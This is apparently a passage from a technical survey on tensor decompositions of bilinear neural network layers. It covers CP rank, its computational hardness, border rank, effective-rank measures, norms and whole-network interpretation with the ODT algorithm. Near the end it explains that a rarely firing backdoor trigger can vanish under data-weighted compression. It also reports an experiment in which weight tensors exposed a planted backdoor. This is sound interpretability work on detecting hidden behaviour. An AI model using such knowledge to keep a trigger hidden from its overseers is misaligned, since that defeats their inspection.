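If the raw tensor's decomposition into 2,048 terms is unique, computing it just gives back the layer's hidden units, which anyone with the weights already has. A CP decomposition of the raw tensor can reveal something new only if it uses fewer terms than there are hidden units or is an approximation.

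### The freedom that symmetrising adds

The CP decomposition of the symmetrised tensor is less likely to be unique. Consider a hidden unit that multiplies the directions u and v. Its product equals

¼(t·u·x + v·x/t)² − ¼(t·u·x − v·x/t)²

for any nonzero number t. Each value of t gives a different pair of squares, and thus a different pair of rank-one terms with the same sum. Both terms write to the same output direction, so the k-rank for the output mode is 1 and Kruskal's condition fails. A single hidden unit of this kind is enough to make a decomposition of S non-unique if the decomposition includes such a pair. A layer of squared units avoids the problem, because its raw and symmetrised tensors are the same.

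One solution is to treat each product as a single piece and look for a decomposition of S into hidden units instead of rank-one terms. The pair of directions in one product is unique up to order and scale, because a polynomial factorises in only one way. For a single output with several products, however, the choice of products is not unique. For example,

x₁² − x₂² + x₃² − x₄² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) + (x₃ + x₄)(x₃ − x₄)

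and pairing x₁ with x₄ and x₃ with x₂ gives two different products with the same sum. A result by Massarenti and Mella implies that this always happens for a typical sum of two or more such products in one output.

Several outputs can remove the ambiguity if they combine the products in different proportions, just as we could identify a and b above by using the second output. We can't tell from the limits in the table when this works, because they apply to sums of rank-one terms. Massarenti and Mella's theorem allows other kinds of pieces, but to use it here we would have to prove that products meet its conditions.

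Even when the set of hidden units is unique, the two input directions within each unit are not fully determined. Swapping them, or doubling one and halving the other, doesn't change the output. A bilinear layer therefore gives no basis for saying that one direction detects a feature and the other supplies a value. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) points out that gated layers generally lack this freedom. Swapping the directions of a SwiGLU unit changes its output, because only one of them passes through the gate function. Multiplying one direction and dividing the other by the same factor usually changes the output too, but with a ReLU gate it has no effect if the factor is positive. The two directions therefore have better-defined roles in gated layers than in bilinear layers, although gated layers, unlike bilinear ones, have no exact third-order tensor.

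## Why CP rank is hard to compute and to approximate

We can calculate the CP rank of the running example by hand, but a layer with 512 inputs would need a program to find the smallest number of terms. No program can do this quickly for every tensor unless many other famously hard problems also have fast solutions. Approximation is difficult for a different reason, because some tensors have no best approximation with a given number of terms.

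### How a tensor can encode equations

The difficulty arises because a tensor can encode a system of equations. Take the equation ab = c and the matrix with rows

(1, 0, c), (0, 1, a) and (−1, b, 0)

Its determinant is c − ab, and its first two rows are always independent, so its rank is 2 if ab = c and 3 otherwise.

Now let a = 3 and c = 2, and treat b as unknown. The matrix is then a fixed part plus b times a matrix with a single 1, in row 3 and column 2. Stack the two parts as the slices of a 3×3×2 tensor. The second slice is an outer product, and Johan Håstad showed that some shortest decomposition of the tensor uses it as one of the terms. Any multiple of that term can also go into the first slice at no extra cost, and this multiple plays the role of b. The other terms only have to produce what is left of the first slice, for whichever b makes that easiest. So

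CP rank = 1 + the lowest rank the matrix can have for any b

Here b = 2/3 gives a matrix of rank 2, so the tensor has CP rank 3. If a = 0 instead, the equation becomes 0·b = 2, which has no solution, and the CP rank is 4. So computing the tensor's CP rank tells us whether the equation has a solution.

A single linear equation is easy to solve, but *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* (Schaefer and Stefankovič, 2016) shows that the construction also works for an arbitrary system of polynomial equations. Schaefer and Stefankovič break the system into steps such as c = ab and c = a + b. Each step becomes one 3×3 block on the diagonal of a large matrix, and extra entries and unknowns ensure that the part belonging to each unknown still has rank one. With m steps and s unknowns, the CP rank is at most s + 2m exactly when the system has a solution.

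The reverse direction is simpler, because the statement "this tensor is a sum of k outer products" is a system of polynomial equations in the entries of the vectors. Computing CP rank and solving polynomial systems are therefore equally hard, up to a polynomial factor in the running time.

### Which numbers the terms may use

A tensor's CP rank depends on which numbers may appear in the terms. Finding the terms means solving polynomial equations, and some of these, like b² = 2, have real solutions but no rational ones. A tensor of whole numbers can therefore have a lower rank over the reals than over the rationals.

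Håstad proved the first hardness result in 1990, using a construction based on logical formulas. The result covers the rational numbers and finite fields, such as the integers modulo a prime. Hillar and Lim (2013) adapted the proof to the real and complex numbers in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard*. Schaefer and Stefankovič then found the exact difficulty over any field, and Shitov (2016), in *How hard is the tensor rank?*, proved a stronger version that includes the integers.

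| Numbers allowed in the terms | Difficulty of deciding whether the CP rank is at most k |
|---|---|
| A finite field | NP-complete |
| Complex numbers | Same as solving polynomial systems over the complex numbers; NP-hard |
| Real numbers | Same as solving polynomial systems over the reals; NP-hard, probably harder than the complex case |
| Rational numbers | Same as finding rational solutions; nobody knows an algorithm that always works |
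| Integers | Undecidable: no algorithm can always work |

The row for real numbers applies to neural networks because, although a computer stores weights as fractions, the entries of the vectors in a decomposition can be any real numbers. An algorithm for computing the rank over the reals exists, and the memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the tensor, but no known version is fast enough for large tensors.

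Shitov also proved Hillar and Lim's conjecture that the problem remains NP-hard for symmetric tensors when every term must use the same vector in all three modes. Finding the smallest number of such terms is the same as finding the fewest cubes of weighted sums needed to express a given cubic polynomial.

### Approximate answers are hard too

In *Relative Error Tensor Low Rank Approximation*, Song, Woodruff and Zhong (2017) showed that CP rank is hard even to approximate beyond a certain accuracy, though a rough count might be enough for an interpreter. They used Håstad's construction, which turns a logical formula with n variables and m clauses into a tensor. If some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, the tensor has CP rank at most 4n + 2m. They proved that the rank is higher by a fixed proportion if every assignment leaves a substantial share of the clauses unsatisfied.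 Telling these two kinds of formula apart takes nearly exponential time under a standard assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. So under that assumption, for some constant c greater than 1, no fast method can always tell a tensor of rank at most k from one of rank at least ck.

*Tensor Rank is Hard to Approximate* (Swernofsky, 2018) gives a value for such a constant by proving that approximating CP rank to within a factor of about 1.0005 is NP-hard. Neither result rules out a fast method that is always correct to within a factor of two, which would be accurate enough for most claims about interpretability.

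Another option is to allow more terms than the minimum. Song and colleagues give a fast algorithm whose squared error is at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible with k terms, but it uses on the order of k²/ε² terms. For k = 50, k² alone is 2,500, more than the 2,048 hidden units of the TinyStories layer. Their algorithm that uses only k terms takes time exponential in k²/ε.

Even fitting one term is hard. The best rank-one approximation of a matrix is the first term of its SVD, but Hillar and Lim proved that finding the best rank-one approximation of a third-order tensor is NP-hard. This amounts to finding the tensor's spectral norm, the largest value obtained by multiplying each mode by a unit vector. *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard* (2026) shows that a threshold version of this kind of problem is at least as hard as solving systems of real polynomial equations.

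### Border rank

The second difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing time. The running example, f(x) = (2·x₁·x₂, x₁²), has a symmetrised tensor S of CP rank 3, so no two rank-one terms add up to it. But consider a layer with only two squared units, (x₁ + εx₂)² and x₁², where ε is a small number. Let output 2 be the second unit, and let output 1 be

((x₁ + εx₂)² − x₁²)/ε = 2·x₁·x₂ + ε·x₂²

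Output 2 is exactly right, and output 1 is off by only ε·x₂². For x = (3, 5), the results are:

| ε | Output 1 | Output 2 | Size of each term | Error of the tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 122.5 − 90 = 32.5 | 9 | about 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 930.25 − 900 = 30.25 | 9 | about 100 | 0.01 |
| Exact function | 30 | 9 | | 0 |

By making ε smaller, we can get as close to S as we like with two terms, but never reach it. The two terms grow like 1/ε and almost cancel. (Output 1 on its own would need only two squares for an exact match. The third becomes necessary because both outputs have to share the same squares.)

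The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms whose sum can approximate it arbitrarily closely. For S it is 2. It can't be 1, because the unfoldings of S have rank 2, and a limit of matrices of rank r has rank at most r. For the same reason, a matrix's border rank always equals its rank, so the interaction matrix of a single output has no gap between the two.

A tensor's CP rank can be much larger than its border rank. According to de Silva and Lim, in *Tensor rank and the ill-posedness of the best low-rank approximation problem*, a limit of tensors of rank 2 has rank at most 3, but the jump can be arbitrarily large when starting from higher ranks. Ganesh, Koiran and Oliveira (2026), in *Polynomial Bounds on Degeneration Order from Commutativity Properties of Tensor Slices*, prove that the CP rank is at most twice the border rank for one class of tensors whose slices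 meet certain conditions.

### When no best approximation exists

S has no best two-term approximation. Every such approximation has some error, and a small enough ε gives another with less.

De Silva and Lim prove that, for third-order tensors of any size from 2×2×2 upwards, the tensors without a best rank-two approximation fill a region of positive volume, so a random tensor can be one of them. Measuring the error differently doesn't fix this. A best approximation does always exist for rank one, and for matrices at any rank.

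In the smallest case we can see where the region lies. Add a small multiple of x₂² to output 2 of the running example:

f(x) = (2·x₁·x₂, x₁² + δ·x₂²)

Brown, Kileel and Kolda (2025), in *The Fascinating World of 2 × 2 × 2 Tensors*, describe the hyperdeterminant, a polynomial in the tensor's eight entries. Its sign determines the tensor's rank. For this layer it equals 4δ, and the CP rank is 2 if δ is positive and 3 if δ is zero or negative. Layers with δ = 0.0001 and δ = −0.0001 therefore have different CP ranks, although no interpreter would describe them differently. Brown, Kileel and Kolda also show that no 2×2×2 tensor of rank 3 has a best rank-two approximation.

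The case δ = 0.0001 is also instructive because the tensor has an exact decomposition into two terms:

2·x₁·x₂ = 50·(x₁ + 0.01·x₂)² − 50·(x₁ − 0.01·x₂)²

x₁² + 0.0001·x₂² = ½(x₁ + 0.01·x₂)² + ½(x₁ − 0.01·x₂)²

The decomposition meets Kruskal's condition, so it is unique. The CP rank is low and the decomposition is exact, but it represents a product of two inputs as the difference between two very large squares in nearly the same direction.

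Tucker rank is easy to compute and avoids most of these problems. A best approximation of any given Tucker rank always exists, because unfolding ranks can't rise in a limit. Finding it is NP-hard even for Tucker rank (1, 1, 1), where it is the best rank-one approximation, but the higher-order SVD gives a usable approximation with a known error bound.

### What happens in actual fits

Arefin and colleagues encountered border rank when fitting k-th powers to x₁ᵏ⁻¹x₂. When they used two or more powers, but too few for an exact match, the loss usually stalled between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, and five times as many optimisation steps changed it by at most 10%.

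For k = 3 they also measured the size of the terms. Up to a factor of three, the target x₁²·x₂ has the same tensor as the running example, so these fits show what a program would do with S:

| Number of cubes | Relative squared error | Largest term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.385 |
| 2 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² | 83 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.47 |

The figures for two cubes are what the formula

((x₁ + εx₂)³ − (x₁ − εx₂)³)/(6ε) = x₁²·x₂ + ε²·x₂³/3

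gives for ε of about 0.002. The optimiser had apparently found the cancelling pair and followed it towards smaller ε. The resulting terms are also very unstable. Their condition number, which measures how strongly small changes in the tensor affect the terms, was about 44 million, compared with 1.7 for an exact fit with one product-type unit.

A loss of 10⁻¹² would pass for an exact fit in nearly any other setting, so someone who looked only at the loss would report a rank of 2. The problem is visible in the size of the terms. Arefin and colleagues prove that if a fit with a fixed number of terms gets closer and closer to a target that needs more, its largest term must grow without limit. They also prove that capping the total size of the terms ensures that a best approximation exists, with an error above zero whenever there are too few terms. However, the number of terms needed then depends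 on the cap as well as on the tensor.

Fits can also overstate the rank, because the optimiser may miss a solution with fewer terms. In one test, Arefin and colleagues built polynomials in three variables from three product-type units, then tried to recover them with three units from 60 random starting points. They succeeded in 80% of attempts at degree 3 and 17% at degree 4, but never at degrees 5 or 6. For another polynomial, which two units can express exactly, eight attempts all ended with a loss of 0.25, but a longer run of 40 attempts found the exact answer ten times.

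### What a fitted decomposition establishes

Suppose a researcher fits a sum of 600 rank-one terms to the weight tensor of a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, and a small error remains. The layer's tensor is then close to a tensor of CP rank at most 600, but its own CP rank could be much higher, because only an exact fit would guarantee that it is at most 600.

Unfoldings have only 512 rows at this width, so they can't give a lower bound on the rank above 512. More elaborate rearrangements, called Koszul flattenings, can give lower bounds up to about twice the width, or 1,024. For a layer with 2,048 hidden units, this leaves a wide gap between the lower and upper bounds we can prove.

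Mathematicians also struggle to prove that a particular tensor has high rank, even though almost every 512×512×512 tensor has a rank of at least 87,496. *Border rank lower bounds for families of GL(V)-invariant tensors* (Gondi, 2025) reports that, apart from some special cases, all known lower bounds for explicit tensors are far below the generic rank. *Explicit tensors beyond the linear flattening barrier* (2026) cites a construction of m×m×m tensors whose border rank exceeds 2.02m. Progress often comes one tensor at a time. For example, *Border rank lower bounds beyond weak border apolarity* (2026) develops new methods and uses them to determine the border rank of three tensors.

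The vectors in a decomposition are sometimes enough to show that no shorter decomposition exists. Kruskal's condition uses the k-ranks of the decomposition's three sets of vectors. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) shows that if these k-ranks add up to at least 2r + 1, where r is the number of terms, then the CP rank and the border rank both equal r, so no sum of fewer terms can come arbitrarily close to the tensor. Like Kruskal's condition, this result can apply to the raw tensor of the digit classifier but not to that of the TinyStories layer. If a decomposition only approximates a layer's tensor, the theorem applies to the approximation and not to the layer's tensor.

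The size of the terms matters more for interpretation than their exact number. In the approximation with ε = 0.01, the two terms contribute 930.25 and −900 to an output of about 30. Neither term corresponds to anything the layer does separately, because their directions are almost identical and the product x₁x₂ comes only from the small difference between them. Yet deleting either term, a common way to test whether a component matters, changes the output by a factor of about 30, which makes both look extremely important. A report of a CP fit should therefore give the size of the largest term relative to the whole tensor, along with the number of terms and the error.

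### Why real layers might be easier

Hardness results are about the worst case, so they show only that no fast method works for every tensor. Their proofs use tensors built to encode equations or logical formulas. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce such tensors, and some large classes of tensors are easy.

Tensors of very low rank are one exception to the worst-case hardness results. *Reconstruction Algorithms for Low-Rank Tensors and Depth-3 Multilinear Circuits* (Bhargava, Saraf and Volkovich, 2021) gives an algorithm that finds the exact CP rank and a shortest decomposition in polynomial time when the rank is below a fixed constant. This is useful in principle, but the algorithm is for exact decompositions with a few terms, and trained weights are noisy.

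A more practical method goes back to Robert Jennrich. It uses the matrix that proved the running example has rank 3. Suppose the tensor is a sum of terms whose input vectors are the columns of B and C. The method then has four steps:

1. Choose two output directions at random and compute their interaction matrices, M₁ = B E₁ Cᵀ and M₂ = B E₂ Cᵀ, where E₁ and E₂ are diagonal.
2. Form M₂M₁⁻¹ = B (E₂E₁⁻¹) B⁻¹. Its eigenvectors are the columns of B, up to scale.
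3. Do the same with the transposed matrices to get the columns of C, and match the two sets by their eigenvalues.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for the output vectors.

For example, a layer could have outputs (a·x)² + (b·x)² and (a·x)² − (b·x)², where a and b are 60 degrees apart. If we use the two outputs themselves as the directions, M₂M₁⁻¹ has eigenvectors a and b, with eigenvalues 1 and −1. At width 512, the whole procedure takes a few operations on 512×512 matrices and one least-squares problem.

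The method works if the columns of B are linearly independent, the columns of C are linearly independent, and no two terms have proportional output vectors. (If there are fewer terms than inputs, one first restricts the matrices to the subspace that the terms use.) These conditions also have to hold by a safe margin. In the running example with the extra δ·x₂², the eigenvectors are (1, √δ) and (1, −√δ), which merge as δ approaches zero. Near δ = 0, a change of 0.0001 in one entry of the tensor moves them by 0.01. At δ = 0 only one eigenvector is left and the method fails.

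The raw tensor of the TinyStories layer can't meet the first condition, because 2,048 vectors in a 512-dimensional space can't be linearly independent. The digit classifier with 512 hidden units and 512 inputs could meet all the conditions, but the method would only recover its hidden units.

The symmetrised tensor is more interesting but harder to decompose. Each hidden unit that multiplies two different directions contributes two rank-one terms with the same output vector, which breaks the third condition. The two terms share an eigenvalue, so the method finds only the plane that contains both input directions, but factoring the product within that plane recovers the directions themselves. However, the input directions of all the hidden units must now be independent, so a layer with 512 inputs can have at most 256 hidden units. The digit classifier has twice that many, and the TinyStories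 layer has eight times as many. Even a smaller layer would fail if several hidden units read the same feature.

The method could still work on part of a layer. If 100 well-separated terms made up nearly all of the tensor, a researcher could restrict the matrices to the subspace those terms use, run the method there and improve the result with an ordinary fit. The theorems don't show whether trained layers have such a dominant group of terms, so that would have to be tested empirically.

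The best reply to the hardness results may be that interpreters don't need the exact CP rank. They need a short list of terms that reproduces the layer well, and a trained layer already has a list of 2,048, one for each hidden unit. A fit can start from those units instead of from random vectors, then merge or remove them one at a time and record the error after each step. If training used weight decay, the starting terms will be of moderate size, but a cap is still necessary to keep them from growing during the fit.

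## How cut-offs, norms and layers change a measured rank

Because trained weights are noisy, any claim of low rank depends on which errors researchers ignore, how they measure them, and whether they examine one layer or the whole network. The field has had little time to settle on conventions. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* discusses only three substantive works on interpretability.

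### Eight ranks for one matrix

An effective rank is a formula that turns a list of singular values into a rough count of the large ones. Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022), in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, list seven of them. Another common one is the participation ratio, which *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses to measure how varied language models' answers are. To compare them, take a 101×101 matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1:

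| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values above a noise threshold | number of σ above about 2.86 times the median | 1 |
| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 2 |
| Participation ratio of the squared values | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | about 4 |
| Nuclear rank | Σσ / σ₁ | 11 |
| (L1/L2)² | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | about 60 |
| Components for 90% of the squared norm | smallest k whose top k values reach 90% of Σσ² | 81 |
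| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ p ln p), where p = σ / Σσ | about 89 |
| Exact rank | number of nonzero σ | 101 |

In the fifth row, L1 is the sum of the singular values and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares. The formula is the participation ratio applied to the singular values instead of their squares. This change alone raises the result from 4 to 60.

For a matrix whose k nonzero singular values are all equal, the five smooth formulas (stable rank, nuclear rank, entropy rank and the two participation ratios) all give k. They disagree here because the large value accounts for half of the squared norm but only 9% of the sum of the singular values. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio can't exceed the entropy-based measure computed from the same values, and that the two give similar results when the values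 decay smoothly. They can differ more when there are a few large values and a long tail, which is roughly the pattern in the eigenvalues of the not-good feature.

One very large singular value can also make the others seem negligible. If the 10 in the example were 100, the stable rank would be 1.01 and a single component would hold 99% of the squared norm, even though the other hundred components would be unchanged.

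For interpretation, the most useful figure is probably the number of components needed for a stated error, because it shows how many components there are to interpret and how much they leave out. That number still depends on the threshold: in the example, capturing 50% of the squared norm takes one component, and capturing 99% takes 99. Keeping 90% of the squared norm is also less accurate than it sounds, because the error is then √0.1, or 32%, of the norm.

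### Random weights as a baseline

Thibeault and colleagues point out that one can't call the effective rank of a single matrix low or high without something to compare it with, so they divide it by the size of the matrix. But even random matrices have ratios well below 1.

The singular values of a large N×N matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/N spread from 0 to 2 in a known pattern, so we can calculate the matrix's effective ranks. Its stable rank is about N/4, and the largest 51% or so of its components hold 90% of the squared norm. A symmetric random matrix gives the same figures. For a 512×512 interaction matrix, a stable rank of 128 or a count of 261 components for 90% of the squared norm would therefore be no evidence of structure.

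Multiplying matrices lowers these figures further. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) argues that networks are biased towards low effective rank before any training, because a product of matrices can't have a higher rank than any of its factors. A product of random square matrices still has full exact rank, but its effective rank falls. The product of two random 512×512 matrices has a stable rank of about 76, and the product of three has a stable rank of about 54.

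Training also biases the rank. The same paper cites a proof that weight decay lowers the stable rank and, in deep networks without nonlinear functions, eventually drives every weight matrix to rank one. *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2026) studies a simplified model in which the effective rank after long training fell steadily as the number of layers grew, and larger initial weights led to a higher final rank. The model often settled on a low-rank solution even though another solution separated the classes by a wider margin. A low rank may therefore reflect the depth, weight decay and initial weights as much as the task.

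Measuring the rank of an untrained network of the same shape would show how much of the low rank comes from the architecture. Training another copy with the same settings on randomly shuffled labels could isolate the effect of the training method, although memorising labels is a different task and may need a higher rank. Both controls take little compute for the small networks in this literature.

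Noise thresholds also come from the theory of random matrices. Suppose a matrix is the sum of the random matrix above and one real component with singular value s. If s is greater than 1, a singular value appears near s + 1/s (about 3.33 for s = 3), outside the range of the noise. If s is less than 1, no singular value stands out, however large the matrix. Counting the values above the threshold gives the number of components that noise can't explain, but the count can leave out weak but real components. The theory also assumes that everything else in the matrix is noise, which wasn't true of the not-good feature's 510 smaller eigenvalues.

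### What the Frobenius norm measures

All these formulas use singular values, which depend on a choice of norm. The usual choice is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the input axes doesn't change it, so it weights all input directions equally, including those in which the network's activations never point.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues connect a norm of this kind to the network's behaviour. Suppose the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, with independent coordinates of mean 0 and variance 1. For an output with interaction matrix Q, the average of the squared output is

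2 × (sum of the squared entries of Q) + (sum of the diagonal entries of Q)²

For the running example's two outputs, 2·x₁·x₂ and x₁², this gives 2·2 + 0 = 4 and 2·1 + 1 = 3. The plain squared Frobenius norms are 2 and 1.

The same calculation can compare two layers. For each output, it multiplies the matching entries of the two interaction matrices, adds up the products, doubles the result and adds the product of the two diagonal sums. The total over all outputs is the average dot product of the two layers' outputs on Gaussian inputs, and dividing it by the sizes of the two layers gives a similarity between −1 and 1. This is the Gaussian metric, and it requires no data. For polynomials of higher degree, the formula has more terms of the same kind, one for each number of input pairs that are summed within a tensor.

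Under the Frobenius norm, x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of 0, because their matrices share no nonzero entries. Under the Gaussian metric, the diagonal term raises the similarity to 1/3, because neither output is ever negative. The diagonal sum is the average output, so the metric gives a lot of weight to an output that is large but nearly constant. For example, with 512 inputs, x₁² + x₂² + … + x₅₁₂² has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of only 32, and the diagonal term makes up 99.6% of its squared size.

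The algorithm that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues give for bilinear layers leaves out the diagonal term. It computes the ordinary Frobenius product of the symmetrised tensors, up to a factor of two, so some of their results may use that simpler norm.

They also tested whether the metric still predicts behaviour when the inputs aren't Gaussian. They trained small bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions, and compared the similarity of the networks' weights with the similarity of their outputs. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the distributions. In the ninth, the fourth number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. The fourth number was almost never the right answer, so the metric counted a substantial part of the weights that had no influence on the result. Language models may be closer to this case, since their activations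 can leave many directions almost unused. Four inputs are too few to tell how large the effect would be.

### Weighting by data

The obvious remedy is to count errors in proportion to how much they matter on real inputs, as engineers who compress language models already do. *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM* (2025) explains that the weights of some layers may not be low rank, so truncating their SVD badly damages the model, but that activations tend to be low rank. Its method therefore minimises the error in the layer's output on sample data instead of the error in the weights.

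For an ordinary weight matrix, *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) describes how to find the best approximation of this kind with the SVD. The method rescales the weights according to the sizes and correlations of the activations, truncates the SVD of the rescaled matrix, and undoes the rescaling. A bilinear layer would need averages of products of four activations, because its squared output contains such products.

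The paper describes calibration data as a way to separate "functionally critical from redundant parameters". A mechanism that rarely fires will look redundant by this test. Suppose a layer has two outputs, x₁² and 5x₂². The input x₁ is always 1 or −1, while x₂ is a trigger that equals 1 on one input in 10,000 and is 0 otherwise. The trigger accounts for 96% of the total squared weight but only 0.25% of the average squared output. An approximation limited to one component therefore keeps the trigger under the plain norm but deletes it under the data-weighted norm. If the calibration sample contains no triggered input, the data-weighted error of deleting the trigger is exactly zero.

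The backdoor experiment on photographed house numbers is a real example of this problem. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues put the trigger on 10% of the training images, and the symmetrised tensors revealed the change much more clearly than outputs on clean images did. Comparing the weight matrices one by one, without combining them into a tensor, scored in between but couldn't identify the affected output.

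The same approach also detected an ordinary change. After a network's training on 9s stopped, the part of the tensor for that digit again resembled its state before the network had learned 9s, and it returned to resembling the trained state when training on 9s resumed.

These experiments support using a data-independent norm when the concern is hidden behaviour, although truncation could still remove the backdoor. The data-weighted norm is better for compressing a model for everyday use. An analysis could report results under both norms. A direction that is important in the weights but almost never active would merit a closer look.

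*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation's faithfulness relative to a distance and a set of inputs, both of which the interpreter chooses.

### Why one layer can mislead

The measured rank of a single layer also depends on how the network represents the numbers that pass between layers. If a network applies matrix A and then matrix B, replacing A with UA and B with BU⁻¹ leaves the combined function unchanged for any invertible matrix U. CompInterp, a tutorial by some of the researchers working on bilinear networks, calls this gauge freedom.

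For example, let A and B both be the two-by-two identity. The stable rank of A is 2. If we multiply the first output of A by 100 and divide the corresponding column of B by 100, the network still computes the same function, but the stable rank of A falls to 1.0001. Here the measured rank changes because we rescaled the weights, whereas in the earlier example it changed with longer SAE training while the layer's weights stayed fixed.

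Even without such rescaling, a layer may compute many things that later layers ignore, and one can't tell from that layer alone which of its outputs matter. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by measuring each connection between layers in the context of the whole network.

A χ-net consists of a linear map from the input (the embedding), a stack of bilinear layers, and a linear map to the output (the unembedding). Each layer also has the usual constant input of 1. Because each bilinear layer uses its input twice, expanding a three-layer network gives a tree with one output at the top and eight copies of the embedding at the bottom. The whole tree is one enormous tensor. The method analyses this tensor without building it.

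### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

The algorithm, ODT for short, extends the higher-order SVD to such trees. It has three steps:

1. **Orthogonalise, from the input upwards.** Unfold the embedding or layer into a matrix and factor it as RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. Keep Q in its place and multiply R into both inputs of the next layer. At the end, everything left over is in the unembedding.
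2. **Diagonalise, from the output downwards.** For each connection, compute a symmetric matrix G, called a Gram matrix, from the parts of the network above it. At the top, G is UᵀU, where U is the new unembedding. Each lower G follows from the one above it and the layer in between. The eigenvectors of G become the new axes for that connection.
3. **Truncate.** At each connection, keep the axes with the largest eigenvalues and multiply the projection onto them into the layers on either side.

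The first two steps don't change the function. After the first step, the part of the network below a connection stretches all directions equally. Each eigenvalue of G is therefore the amount of the whole network's squared norm that passes through the corresponding axis. A direction that has no effect on the output of later layers gets an eigenvalue of zero, however large its weights were in the original layer.

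The truncation has an error bound. A network with L layers has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 connections when written out as a tree, which is 15 for three layers. If the truncation drops at most a share ε²/15 of the squared norm at each connection, the relative error of the whole tensor is at most ε. A guaranteed error of 10% thus allows a loss of only 0.067% per connection. (The paper states the condition using the Frobenius norm of G, which squares the eigenvalues a second time and understates the loss. For the spectrum with one 10 and a hundred 1s, dropping all the 1s would count as a loss of 1%, although it removes half of the squared norm.)

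The bound limits error in the tensor and constrains the outputs less tightly. With three layers, the output error can be as large as the tensor error times the eighth power of the input's norm, so doubling the norm multiplies the limit by 256. Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

The number of operations grows as L·h⁴, where L is the number of layers and h is the width. For three layers of width 256, that is about 13 billion, which is very little. Memory is the bigger obstacle for wide networks, because the method stores a full third-order tensor for each layer. At a width of 4,096, each tensor has 69 billion entries.

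### Results on house numbers

Dooms and colleagues applied ODT to a network with three bilinear layers of width 256, trained on the SVHN dataset of photographed house numbers. Its accuracy was about 85%, roughly two percentage points below a comparable ReLU network. They measured the effective dimension of each connection, once with an SVD of the separate layers and once with ODT:

| Connection | Layer by layer | Whole network |
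|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to unembedding | 229.2 | 5.7 |

Removing about 70% of the dimensions didn't reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. The new axes also looked meaningful. Some of the axes closest to the input resembled edge detectors or rough digits, and the tensors of the first two layers had few large entries.

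Parts of the large contrast between the two columns have simpler explanations, most clearly in the last row. The unembedding has only ten outputs, so at most ten directions at that connection can affect them. An untrained network would also score 10 or less there. At least 246 of the 256 dimensions at this connection are therefore redundant by design, and they may be part of the 70%.

The constant input explains the very low figures in the first two rows. About 90% of the norm of the first two layers belongs to interactions with the constant, so those layers mostly compute weighted sums. When Dooms and colleagues left the constant out, the effective dimension was about 14 at every connection except the last, where it can't exceed ten.

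A small calculation shows how a connection with 14 image directions can have a measured rank near 2. Suppose that 14 equally important directions carry the image information, that the first two layers are exactly linear, and that the third multiplies pairs of those directions. In the written-out tree, two of the eight branches at the bottom carry image information and six carry only the constant. One level up, two of the four branches carry image information, and at the input of the third layer both branches do. The participation ratio of the squared singular values at these three levels would be 1.8, 3.7 and 14, close to the reported 2.1, 3.3 and 13.3. So the first connection doesn't seem much simpler than the third. It has about the same number of image directions, but the constant takes up more of the norm.

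This agreement also suggests that the ODT figures come from squared singular values. The paper doesn't give its formula, and if the layer-by-layer figures used unsquared values, that would account for part of the gap. For the matrix at the start of this section, the measured rank is 4 with squared values and 60 with unsquared ones.

Even with these corrections, about 14 dimensions out of 256 is low, and measuring each layer separately did not reveal it. The result is good evidence that measuring one layer at a time can miss a simple structure that spans several layers. It is much weaker evidence that training produced the structure, because the paper reports no untrained network for comparison. The weight decay of 1.0, the same as in the main MNIST experiments, probably lowered the rank.

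### What a nearly linear network can show

The network as a whole is far from linear, since a linear model reaches only 23% accuracy on this dataset. But if its first two layers mostly compute weighted sums, it behaves much like a single bilinear layer with a linear map in front. That made the network easier to interpret. Dooms and colleagues took the main eigenvector for each digit in the last layer, traced it back through the linear parts of the earlier layers, and got recognisable digits.

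The test was easy. A χ-net with one bilinear layer reached 83.8% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for the three-layer network, so the extra layers contributed little. The experiment can't show how compact the connections would be in a network whose task requires multiplying features and then multiplying the results. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to have interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

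Whether a network counts as nearly linear also depends on the norm. If we divide all pixel values by ten and multiply the embedding weights by ten, the network gives the same answers, but in the Frobenius norm its quadratic terms become ten times larger relative to its linear terms. The 90% figure and the effective dimensions therefore depend partly on the scale of the pixels. A data-weighted norm would avoid this because it measures each term by its size on actual images, but it would be more likely to miss a rare trigger.

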